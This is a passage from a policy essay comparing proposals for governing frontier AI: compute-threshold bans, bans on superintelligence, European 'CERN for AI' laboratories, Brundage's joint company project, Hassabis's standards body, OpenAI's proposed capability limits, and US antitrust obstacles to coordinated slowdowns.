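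The number of people to police would grow accordingly. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble the computing power for a leading model. Skilled people were scarce too. *Article IX*, from the same draft treaty as the chip definition, quotes a 2025 estimate by David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Inspectors could keep track of groups that small, but not easily of everyone who owns or can rent one server, including thousands of universities and small companies and some private individuals. There will also be many more chips. *Technical Requirements* projected that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

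Hausenloy and colleagues anticipated this problem and propose lowering the limit over time. If it fell to a third of its value each year, it would drop from 10²⁴ FLOP to 4 × 10²¹ after five years, about twice the compute used to train GPT-2. After a little over six years it would reach 10²¹, the bottom of the supervised band in Miotti's treaty, and nothing would be left of the band. Lowering the limit keeps dangerous models illegal, but it would not reduce the number of people able to build them, and it would ban more and more harmless work.

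The limit would work for longer if it started far below the dangerous level. GPT-4 used far more training compute than the proposed limit and did not escape anyone's control, so the limit began well below that level, at least for the methods of 2023. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would have taken at that time, but if it was 10²⁷ FLOP, a fixed limit of 10²⁴ would last a little over six years at the same rate of progress. The ban might also slow the progress that erodes it, because researchers often test new methods on large training runs, but MAGIC's own search for smaller networks could speed up that progress if the results leaked.

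Some later plans therefore restrict research as well as computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* combines limits on training with a ban on certain research, and its Article IX covers how governments would verify the ban. It raises the possibility of treating a researcher's deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Under such a plan, governments would monitor what scientists study as well as count chips. Researchers would probably resent that, as the consultants of 1946 had expected Americans to.

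### Should the consortium be exempt?

The reason for banning large training runs is that nobody knows how to build AGI without losing control of it, and this applies to an international consortium as much as to OpenAI or the American military. Guards and isolated networks keep thieves out, but they may not contain an AI more capable than the people running it.

The threshold makes the difficulty worse. If exceeding it is clearly safe, countries will ask why they can't do so for projects they consider vital. If it might be unsafe, MAGIC shouldn't exceed it either. A ban without exceptions is also easier to defend in public than one that exempts a supposedly more responsible group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, demanded a ban with no exceptions for governments or militaries in TIME in March 2023. He argued that engineers would have to get a superhuman AI right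 on their first critical try and were nowhere near ready.

MAGIC's supporters can reply that part of the danger comes from haste, and that a monopolist can pause for a year without losing anything. Miotti makes this point in *Taking control*, where the cap allows MAGIC to do its research without being drawn into a race. Miotti's 2023 TIME essay also compares the arrangement to research on lethal pathogens, which governments either ban or confine to laboratories with very strict safety rules.

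This reply weakens the argument about the threshold, which is based on the assumption that a training run is equally dangerous whoever carries it out. A company that has three weeks to test a model might release it with a dangerous flaw that a laboratory with three years would have caught.

But MAGIC's ability to stop would help only if its staff knew when to stop. MAGIC is supposed to halt unless it can prove that a model is safe, and nobody has a method for proving that. Biologists know much more about containing a virus than anyone knows about containing a superhuman AI. MAGIC would monitor its training runs closely and be able to abort them, but a system could still become dangerous during training, as it could at a company.

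MAGIC would still face some pressure even without competitors. Its member governments would want the medicines and economic growth they had joined for. If they came to suspect a secret project elsewhere, MAGIC would be in a race again.

The exemption is therefore much easier to justify at the beginning of MAGIC's programme than at the end. Studying models at the level of GPT-4 would break the proposed limit, but developers have already built such models and know roughly what they do. They would have no such experience of the last steps towards AGI. A more cautious version would let MAGIC do the early work freely but require an outside body to approve each larger run. The proposal includes no such body, and the draft treaty has the same weakness. The treaty names no exempt laboratory, but its agency would both research very powerful AI and decide whether there was compelling evidence that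 it could build superintelligence safely, in which case it could lift the ban.

### From a shared laboratory to a prohibition

Miotti's *Taking control* called for a major country such as the United States or Britain to cap training runs at home, and for most of the major AI powers to sign a treaty within a year of the November 2023 summit. By the end of 2024, no country had adopted even the national cap.

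*A Narrow Path*, a longer plan that Miotti and others published in October 2024, would begin with national laws meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The second phase would create international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undermining the arrangement. Researchers would wait until the third phase to work out the science of powerful AI that stays under human control. The plan's tools include licences based on compute thresholds, a duty to justify a system's safety and a ban on AI that improves AI.

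This plan keeps the shared laboratory, now called GUARD, which would again have no lawful competitors. One reader called the plan a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI, with more attention to long-term international stability. The laboratory is less central than it was, though, and the bans would have to work for years without it.

The ban on self-improvement partly addresses the ageing threshold, but its scope is hard to define. When a reader objected that the rule was too broad, the plan's writers replied that it covered only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation instead of written by hand. The reader pointed out that this describes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. Another reader thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres does little to stop people from developing better algorithms.

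*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that includes MAGIC among earlier proposals, recommends strict oversight of AI development above a compute threshold, but without MAGIC's single laboratory. Miotti moved towards a simple ban in *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), which uses the recovery of the ozone layer as an example of the world acting quickly against a common threat. The MAGIC paper had used the same example two years earlier, partly to show that industry had switched to a safer substitute, and it proposed that MAGIC would invent the substitute for AI.

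In a 2026 essay for Persuasion, Miotti calls an international prohibition on superintelligence "the only solution". He considers it urgent partly because better chips and algorithms may soon make monitoring impossible. The tendency of the threshold to become outdated, a limitation of the plan in 2023, is now an argument for acting at once. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in TIME that September, repeats the call and urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

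ControlAI, which Miotti runs, wants to stop "anyone, anywhere" from creating superintelligence, according to its *Superintelligent AI*, which would include an international consortium. Governments could still run a joint laboratory for weaker systems or for safety research, but the laboratory would no longer be the purpose of the scheme.

Dropping the laboratory has political advantages. It removes the exemption from the ban, and nobody has to agree on who would run the laboratory or share out its profits. The polls that Miotti cited in 2023 already fit a ban better than a laboratory monopoly. In Britain, 78% of respondents supported a global watchdog for powerful AI and 74% wanted the government to keep AI from reaching superhuman capabilities, but none of the listed questions was about giving one laboratory a monopoly. ControlAI now has the support of more than 125 British lawmakers. *The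 Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills in both the United States and Britain seek to ban superintelligent AI.

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, thinks that even a ban on superintelligence would lead to a laboratory like MAGIC. Ball was responding to an open letter calling for such a ban. According to Marketing AI Institute's summary of the argument, if a ban can end once the technology is safe, someone has to develop it to that point, probably a body set up by governments. Ball considers this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence" because governments already have armies and police. A permanent ban would avoid the objection, but *A Narrow Path* proposes a ban of 20 years.

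## Europe's plans for a CERN for AI

Unlike Miotti's final proposal, which was a ban with no laboratory, the European proposals would build a large public laboratory for advanced AI and would not ban anything. Their supporters want AI that people can trust, and they also want Europe to stop depending on American companies for it. The plans are inspired by CERN, the physics laboratory, but they copy fewer of its governing rules than the name "CERN for AI" suggests.

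### What CERN's members agreed to

Twelve European countries founded CERN when many of the continent's best scientists were leaving for the United States. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) came into force in September 1954. It limits the organisation to pure research and rules out military work. CERN must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. It must also cooperate with laboratories in its member countries and should try not to duplicate their work.

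Member states contribute according to national income but have equal votes in the Council, so Germany pays far more than a small country for the same vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, and the budget needs two-thirds of the states voting. Hiring or dismissing a Director-General needs two-thirds of all members, while admitting a new member or amending the convention needs all of them. The staff may not take instructions from any government.

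The present text, from 1971, also lets members choose among programmes. A country must join at least one basic programme, but it pays only for the programmes it joins and mostly votes only on those. A government that doubts the value of a new accelerator can stay out of it without leaving CERN or stopping other members from building it. This rule would be useful for an AI laboratory whose members disagreed about which research was safe.

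Members have also been able to leave CERN since 1961, when the convention had been in force for seven years. A state's withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives written notice. Leaving therefore takes between one and two years, but may take longer if the Council has set a longer minimum period for a programme the state has joined. The members can dissolve CERN by agreement at any time, and must do so if fewer than five remain. A country that leaves loses its vote and its place in the programmes but can build any accelerator it likes, whereas under MAGIC a country that left to build its own AI could face sanctions.

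### A budget of more than €30 billion

The most detailed European design comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank that has published two reports on it. The first, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), argued that Europe was falling behind mainly because it lacked scale. The EU's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, many of them old, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024.

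To compete with the leading companies by 2026, they wanted the laboratory to buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each of which contains two AI chips. They put the cost at €31.5 billion over three years:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
| Staff (3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year) | €4.5 billion |
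| Electricity | €1.5 billion |
| Other running costs | €1 billion |

These figures are rough. For instance, the assumptions behind the electricity estimate give about €0.9 billion. A more serious problem is that the companies kept investing. In January 2025 Microsoft said it would spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year alone. CFG answered that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just done very well with comparatively few resources, so the richest developer would not necessarily win. But AI chips last about four years, and CFG accepts that €35 billion would not fund the laboratory for long.

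Juijn and colleagues argue that a cheaper laboratory would be a worse investment. In a market where the best product takes most customers, a slightly inferior model might find almost no users, and the money spent on it would be wasted. They also oppose giving every member country a share of the chips. During a large training run the chips constantly exchange data, so spreading them across a continent makes training much less efficient. They would allow one to five computing campuses and put most of the researchers in a single city. If the project failed, the EU could still rent out the chips.

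### Several research bets at once

Juijn and colleagues would fund three to ten programmes in parallel, because nobody knows yet how to make advanced AI trustworthy. They think companies mostly copy one another's methods and neglect alternatives that might be safer but are riskier investments. MAGIC's founders, by contrast, would have had to pick the right route to safe AI in advance.

One possible programme would try to build systems with mathematical proofs that they stay within set limits. Another would study mechanistic interpretability, which means finding out what the parts of a neural network do and sometimes adjusting them to change its behaviour. A third would build "bounded" systems that imitate human reasoning, as in MAGIC's Cognitive Emulation. If that approach failed, both the laboratory and the rest of the world would have others to fall back on.

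CFG's 2025 blueprint borrows ideas for managing these programmes from ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Each programme would have a director with unusual freedom to award grants and choose partners. The director would spend three months refining the plan and defending it before independent experts, then have five to seven years to carry it out. CFG would accept a success rate of only about a tenth of the programmes if those few made a large enough difference. The laboratory's leaders would need the members' permission to add layers of management between themselves and the programme directors.

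Most programmes with no serious security risk would work through universities and companies across Europe, which would also give more countries a share of the money. Sensitive programmes would use dedicated teams, usually at a secure central site. At least a quarter of the spending on staff and computing would go to basic research on how AI works and how to make it reliable, because CFG expects managers would otherwise drift towards quick results.

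### How open it would be

The plan departs furthest from the real CERN in how it would share its results. Under CFG's proposal, the laboratory would publish the weights of its early models so that small companies could build on them. If later models became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to approved firms. For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and give customers access only through its own service.

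This is sensible for AI, but the laboratory would become more secretive as its work became more important. Its secure section might also develop tools for cyber defence and intelligence gathering, which is hard to reconcile with the original CERN's rule against military work. AI researchers in countries outside the European project might learn very little about its best model, whereas physicists in non-member countries can read CERN's results.

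The security might not be good enough either. Juijn and colleagues use a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. They would start by protecting access to the most sensitive models at level three, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level four is meant to stop most standard operations by the best-equipped state agencies, and only level five might withstand an operation that such an agency made a top priority. They accept that the laboratory may need level five later. Until it reached that level, a foreign government could obtain a European model good enough to matter, which would speed up the race that makes people worry about safety.

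### Who would run it

A board of political representatives, one from each member country, would have the final say. CFG prefers politicians to scientists because AI has become a geopolitical question, and it thinks governments would otherwise exert influence behind the scenes. The board would appoint the Executive Director and approve major decisions to enlarge or release models, but would stay out of daily operations.

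Unlike at CERN, a country's vote could depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. CFG leaves the formula open, and a good deal depends on it. Suppose there were 33 members, half of the voting power was divided equally and the other half followed the money. A country that paid a quarter of the budget would have

½ × (1 ÷ 33) + ½ × 25% ≈ 14%

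of the vote, against 3% if all votes were equal. Two such countries would have 28%. With three small allies paying 1% each, they could block anything that needed two-thirds. The large contributors would probably insist on something like this before they paid for tens of billions of euros' worth of chips.

Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians:

- The Mission Alignment Board would audit the laboratory's most important decisions and publish parts of its findings, which managers could not alter. It would also draft a plan for tightening the laboratory's own governance as AI improved, with triggers agreed in advance.
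- The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on whether to enlarge or release a model. It would help write the laboratory's safety rules and then audit how well managers followed them.

These would be real checks, better than any in the MAGIC proposal, but both boards have weaknesses. The Scaling and Deployment Board would partly audit its own work. Members of the Mission Alignment Board would propose their own successors, subject to the politicians' approval. In one passage, CFG also makes the plan for stricter governance depend on the approval of the Executive Director, who might be the person it was meant to restrain. Neither board could stop a release by itself, so the politicians could publish a model even if the experts thought it dangerous.

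Full members would include EU and European Economic Area countries, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. They would get votes and access to the secure work. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive research. Admitting more countries could require a supermajority of all full members and a separate supermajority of the founders. This would let the founders protect the original mission, but also their own influence. The members could suspend or expel a country that leaked technology or deliberately obstructed the project.

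CFG would set up the project as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships between governments and companies, under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A Joint Undertaking can accept private money, pay competitive salaries and include some countries outside the EU. Its main attraction is speed. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed, while an international treaty like CERN's usually takes years. Staffing can take longer, though. EU auditors found that EuroHPC had only 36 staff in 2023 and was struggling to recruit more.

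### What the EU has built so far

Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, adopted the idea in her 2024 programme for a second term. She promised a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". The projects that followed have been much smaller than what CFG proposed.

One is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), a notice on an EU website for researchers, calls it a virtual institute "envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'" and says it would start with five research topics open to grant applications. The Commission launched the pilot in November 2025. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches ‘RAISE’ to promote use of artificial intelligence in science* puts its funding at €107 million and also mentions a €600 million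 contribution from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Together these sums are about 2% of the budget that CFG proposed. In June 2026 RAISE was still a pilot and was looking for scientists to advise it, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).

RAISE helps scientists use AI and study it. The European Commission's attempt at a leading model is a separate competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which its *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced in February. The competition would choose one project to train an open model with at least 400 billion parameters. The winner would receive up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year.

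That is not much for a frontier model. On the 2024 count of 32,000 chips, 2.5% would be 800. If all of them were H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, a year of training would provide

800 × 0.4 × 990 × 10¹² × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP,

or about half of what GPT-4 took. EuroHPC has added machines since that count, so the winner should get more than this, and better methods now achieve more with the same computation. Even so, a developer would need extraordinary efficiency to match the leading companies on such a share. A run of this size would still have broken MAGIC's original limit.

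A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge in June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* (2026) describes an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages. The Commission followed one of CFG's recommendations, since Juijn and colleagues had warned against dividing small budgets among separate models for different languages. But it chose a consortium for one project and did not create a permanent laboratory.

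In her September 2026 State of the Union speech, von der Leyen said that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, called this a major shift from the previous year, when European AI had been described as "essential to Europe's future independence". The new emphasis was on using AI in industry, and in *State of the Union 2026* (2026) the European Commission promised initiatives for fields such as health, transport and manufacturing. The Commission also planned to bring the main frontier laboratories together to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", that is, to control how fast the most advanced AI develops.

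Von der Leyen did not cancel RAISE or the planned AI gigafactories, which are large computing centres for European developers. But her speech is hard to reconcile with CFG's aim of an institution that could one day build the world's most advanced AI systems.

### Criticism from both directions

Hoos and Irgens, board members of the confederation of European laboratories, list six reasons for CERN's success. A treaty gives CERN legitimacy and stable finances. It is independent of companies, individual governments and the Commission, and only public money pays for it. Each country sends both a scientist and a political delegate to the Council. Its funding is large and lasts for decades. Its people and machines are concentrated in one place. Researchers work there for a time, then take what they have learned back home.

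Hoos and Irgens have an interest in the matter, since a large public laboratory would benefit the researchers they represent. But anyone can check their list against the facts, and RAISE plainly lacks several of the six features. CFG's much more ambitious design also fails on some of them:

| | CERN | CFG's blueprint | RAISE pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty between states | EU Joint Undertaking | Commission pilot within EU research programmes |
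| Site | Laboratory at Geneva | One research hub, one to five computing campuses | None, as a virtual institute |
| Money | Member states, by national income | EU, member states and companies | EU research budget |
| Role of scientists | Delegates on the Council | Expert boards that advise politicians | An advisory board |

CFG made these changes deliberately, mostly to move faster and bring in private money. The disagreement is therefore about durability and speed as well as the Commission's sincerity. Hoos and Irgens want an institution that can outlast several governments, while CFG wants one set up before the technology moves on. A treaty is probably better for a laboratory that must keep dangerous models safe for decades, but it would be little use if it took effect after the most important decisions about AI had been made.

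Critics who care mainly about safety make the opposite complaint, that even a genuine CERN for AI would be a distraction. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong argues that a laboratory trying to catch up does little for safety, and that an agency modelled on the IAEA would be better. On this view, if the European laboratory stays behind, companies it doesn't control will still build the most dangerous systems, and if it catches up, there will be one more competitor at the frontier. Either way, it will take up money, skilled people and political attention that could have gone into inspecting the leading companies.

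CFG's partial answer is that safety methods are useful to everyone if the laboratory publishes them, and that some of the research needs more computing power than universities can afford. A quarter of the €31.5 billion budget would be about €8 billion, roughly a hundred times the £59 million that ARIA, a British research agency, had given to its programme on provably safe AI. Even a laboratory several years behind the companies might make an important discovery with that much money.

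The other three quarters are the problem. CFG wants the laboratory to improve Europe's competitiveness and security from its first day, and member governments would be much more likely to notice a successful product than a better interpretability method. A laboratory that did only safety research would be easier to defend against the objection. It would also need much less money, since it could often work on open models that others had already trained. But it would do less for European independence, which is the main reason governments might pay for a European laboratory.

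A public laboratory might also help regulators, because it is difficult to judge a company's safety claims without people who have trained large models themselves. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that Europe doesn't need to win the race to build ever larger models, but does need enough technical depth in models and hardware. This need is a good reason to have a capable laboratory, though probably not one that costs €30 billion.

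### The blueprint against the four questions

Member governments would control the project, with most of the control going to those that paid the most. Voters could hold their governments to account, but CFG proposes no formal outside oversight of the project's board. Countries outside the project, including most of the developing world, would have no vote on a model that might affect them. This matters less than it would under MAGIC, because the laboratory would have no authority over what those countries did.

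The planners would have to get fewer things right in advance than MAGIC's planners would. They would have several lines of research, could close those that failed, and could change the rules on releasing models as the risks became clearer. This is close to Scott's advice to take small steps and expect surprises. The exception is buying the chips, where CFG argues that small steps would achieve nothing. The members would therefore have to commit about €25 billion early on to data centres whose hardware ages quickly. If this proved a mistake, being able to rent out the chips would make it easier to undo, but only while other people still wanted them.

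Nobody would lose the right to build AI. Other laboratories could test the European laboratory's claims, compete with it and hire its staff, which is a stronger check than either of its expert boards. CFG mentions CERN's seven-year rule as a model for stable funding but does not say how a member could leave the institution it proposes. This omission is less serious because a departing country could start again elsewhere, once it had settled what happened to its money and to any data centre on its territory.

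The same freedom means that the laboratory cannot stop a race. If it halted a training run because the model looked dangerous, OpenAI and its competitors could carry on, and the European governments would soon question why they were funding a project that left them further behind. CFG hopes to start a "race to the top" by showing that trustworthy AI can also be good AI. That could work if customers preferred the safer product and it was nearly as capable, but not if safety made it much worse, the problem that led MAGIC's proponents to demand a monopoly.

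Von der Leyen's plan to talk to the leading companies about their pace is a more direct response to the race, although she has not said what Europe would do if they refused to slow down. A successful European laboratory might give her more influence in those talks, but it would also be another developer that would have to agree to slow down.

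## A joint project formed by the leading companies

A public laboratory in Europe would have to catch up with the American companies. Another option is for those companies to combine their work as they approach AGI, with governments as sponsors. This avoids one of MAGIC's main difficulties, because nobody would have to shut down the existing developers first. But competitors would have to trust one another with their most valuable secrets.

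### Brundage's "CERN for AI"

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wrote the fullest version in late 2024. In it, a growing group of companies and countries would pool their resources in a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. Brundage gives two practical reasons for combining efforts. At present, the best security engineer and the best safety researcher can each help only one developer, which may not have the most capable AI. And if the joint project were far ahead of everyone else, it could, like MAGIC, take its time over safety.

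The participants would work on security first, then on safety, and only then on making AI much more capable. Otherwise thieves would probably steal each advance. Brundage calls this the "5-4-5 plan" because the project would aim for level five on RAND's security scale, then level four (the highest) on a scale of AI safety, then level five on a scale of AI capability.

In the security stage, companies would develop chips that are harder to tamper with and build secure data centres. They might share a site's guards and power supply while each kept its own chips. The US National Security Agency might regularly test the defences by attacking them. Participants might also hide some methods from one another so that one leaker could not reveal everything, though Brundage worries that too much secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to trust the project.

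In the safety stage, companies would test one another's models and give outside scientists secure access to the most capable ones. They would merge their safety policies into one. They would ask governments and the public how much risk to accept, for instance whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is acceptable to reach the next level of capability.

The companies would only then pool computing power, engineers and trade secrets to train AI well beyond human level. Finally, they would spread the benefits through remote access, weaker versions of the AI and perhaps published weights.

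Brundage calls the third stage the most dangerous and expects progress to speed up during it, because no company has most of the relevant chips and each knows methods that the others lack. The plan is meant to allow caution, and the merger would end the race among its members, but it could also bring dangerous capabilities sooner than any member could reach them alone. Brundage thinks even a fairly reckless version might be safer than separate development. This seems too optimistic, because a project that pooled everything before it could protect its weights would let a thief steal every company's best work at once.

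### Joining a little at a time

No company wants to commit first. Brundage suggests small reciprocal steps, in which one company contributes 1% of its computing power, a second does the same, the first raises its share to 3%, and so on. Companies could also sign commitments that take effect only once enough companies have signed.

A simple example shows how far this would have to go. Suppose five developers have 100 units of computing power each and each contributes x units. The project has 5x, while each company keeps 100 − x. The project has more than any company when

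5x > 100 − x, so x > 100 ÷ 6 ≈ 17.

If one company stays out and keeps all 100 units of its computing power, the other four must each contribute more than 25 units for the project to overtake it. The project could therefore have the most computing power while its members kept most of their chips and could go back to working alone. But a company that leaves can't take back the trade secrets it shared.

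Brundage does not want the project to replace private companies entirely. Smaller models would stay outside the project, and companies would keep work such as chip design if they did it better. But the project would become the leading developer of advanced AI, so its members would eventually have little frontier work of their own.

Brundage thinks the biggest obstacle is that nobody has written a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries. Brundage's own plan doesn't settle some of the hardest questions, including who could sell the results. A company can hardly ask its shareholders to approve a merger without knowing that. Brundage is also unsure whether to exclude military work, which governments may care about most.

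National interests are also hard to reconcile. Brundage would like the United States to lead, with its closest intelligence allies and the main chip-making countries joining early. The project would soon have to address the question of China, because China is strong in AI and Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips. Brundage hopes that openness about the security work would help bring in both the United States and China, but admits that they have little or no trust in each other.

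### From Hassabis's dream to a standards body

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has long wanted something similar. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause in developing bigger models if every other major company agreed to one. He answered "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Hassabis said he had always dreamed that the best researchers would take the "final steps" to AGI together in an international equivalent of CERN, with philosophers, economists and social scientists helping to decide what the technology was for.

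Hassabis added that a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards. Wright thought this was an easy answer to give, since nobody expected all the competitors to agree. Wright's point was fair in January, but by September several American companies were discussing a slowdown.

In July 2026 Hassabis published a more modest plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes an American standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States, though models below the frontier would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers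 if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis told Axios that the body should have a majority of independent board members and ideally start work before the end of the year. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) also mentions months of quiet talks with rival companies and the White House. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Satya Nadella, head of Microsoft, praised the idea, according to Peers' *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, preferred a government agency that could block unsafe models. By August, Hassabis had given up the daily running of Google DeepMind and was using the change to press for independent oversight, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026).

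The July essay does not mention CERN or a merger. Hassabis's practical proposal is now the standards body rather than the joint laboratory. The standards body would test models that competing companies had already built, whereas the laboratory would have changed who built them and why. The two ideas are compatible, and a body that could slow all the leading developers at once would make a later collaboration easier to arrange.

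### OpenAI's shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

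This is a request for separate companies to follow common rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", which is an argument against a merger.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Developers usually split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

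log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N.

A lower score means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure about a week earlier and expected new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. But Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total of 90 before dividing by N. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their scores are 0.69 and 0.50, and the second company's model looks much more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, but the companies would still need a common test passage that none of them had used in training.

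The post does not specify what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) concludes in *People must remain in control of the future* that this amounts to no limits at all. That is a reasonable description of the post, but a less reasonable one of Pachocki's version, in which developers would stop at a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a better way to monitor what models are doing.

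The companies are still mostly slowing down separately. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this hurt its competitive position. On the day of Altman and Brockman's post, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

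### Antitrust law

Even an agreement to slow down may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might treat a coordinated pause the same way.

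A safety defence might fail even if a court agreed to hear it. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competition on price would endanger the public. Felstead also notes that the features that make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for cheating, help to prove an illegal agreement.

Four consumers made this argument in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026. Stan explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The complaint doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

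A joint project would be harder to defend under antitrust law than a pause, because it would combine the main competitors as well as restrict what they did. US antitrust guidelines from 2000 generally protected collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20%, but the government withdrew them in late 2024. ICLE, a law and economics centre, wants to restore that figure and allow 25% for joint research. If five developers shared the market equally, any two would together have 40%, which is above both limits.

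The existing routes to permission would help only with part of Brundage's plan:

- The Justice Department can write a letter saying that it does not intend to challenge a collaboration, as it did for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. ProMarket notes that such a letter makes a later case much less likely but does not rule one out.
- A July 2026 Senate bill would exempt agreements to delay or limit AI. The exemption in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) requires that reducing security risks be their exclusive purpose, so it would hardly cover companies that built and sold AGI together.
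- Congress could order developers to stop at specified levels of capability. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but unlikely soon.

Some lawyers are less worried about antitrust law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the talk of a waiver suggests. If so, they could start on Brundage's first two stages now. The third would almost certainly need a special law, so the merger, though described as voluntary, would depend on governments for legislation as well as sponsorship.

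That law would be hard to pass. When AI companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable even if the companies are sincere, because an agreement that makes AI safer can also protect its signatories from competition.

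### Staying out, and the monopoly that follows

Each company would do best if the others slowed down while it kept going. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools for a slowdown.

Conditional commitments reduce the risk of going first but give companies a reason to hold out. If the contract takes effect when four of five companies have signed, the fifth can stay out and sell its products while the others are being careful. If all five must sign, each can demand better terms for its signature. The United States could force its own companies to join, but not Chinese ones. Brundage accepts that outside competitors would limit how long the project could slow down. A project six months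 ahead could stop for about six months before it lost its lead.

If nearly everyone joined, the project would become a de facto monopoly without any ban on competitors. Brundage intends this, and wants the project's lead to be so large that a small project could not catch up even if it ignored safety. Unlike the companies, their customers and smaller competitors would not have agreed to the merger. Brundage compares the project to electricity suppliers, which governments allow to be monopolies on condition that they serve everyone. But a regulator can compare one region's electricity supplier with another's, and could not make such a comparison if there were only one frontier project.

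The merger would also weaken one of the plan's own checks. In the safety stage, testers from competing companies would examine each company's models and would have a strong incentive to find faults. By the third stage, those testers would be colleagues working on the same system, so finding a fault serious enough to stop the project would also end their own work on it.

### Who would have a vote

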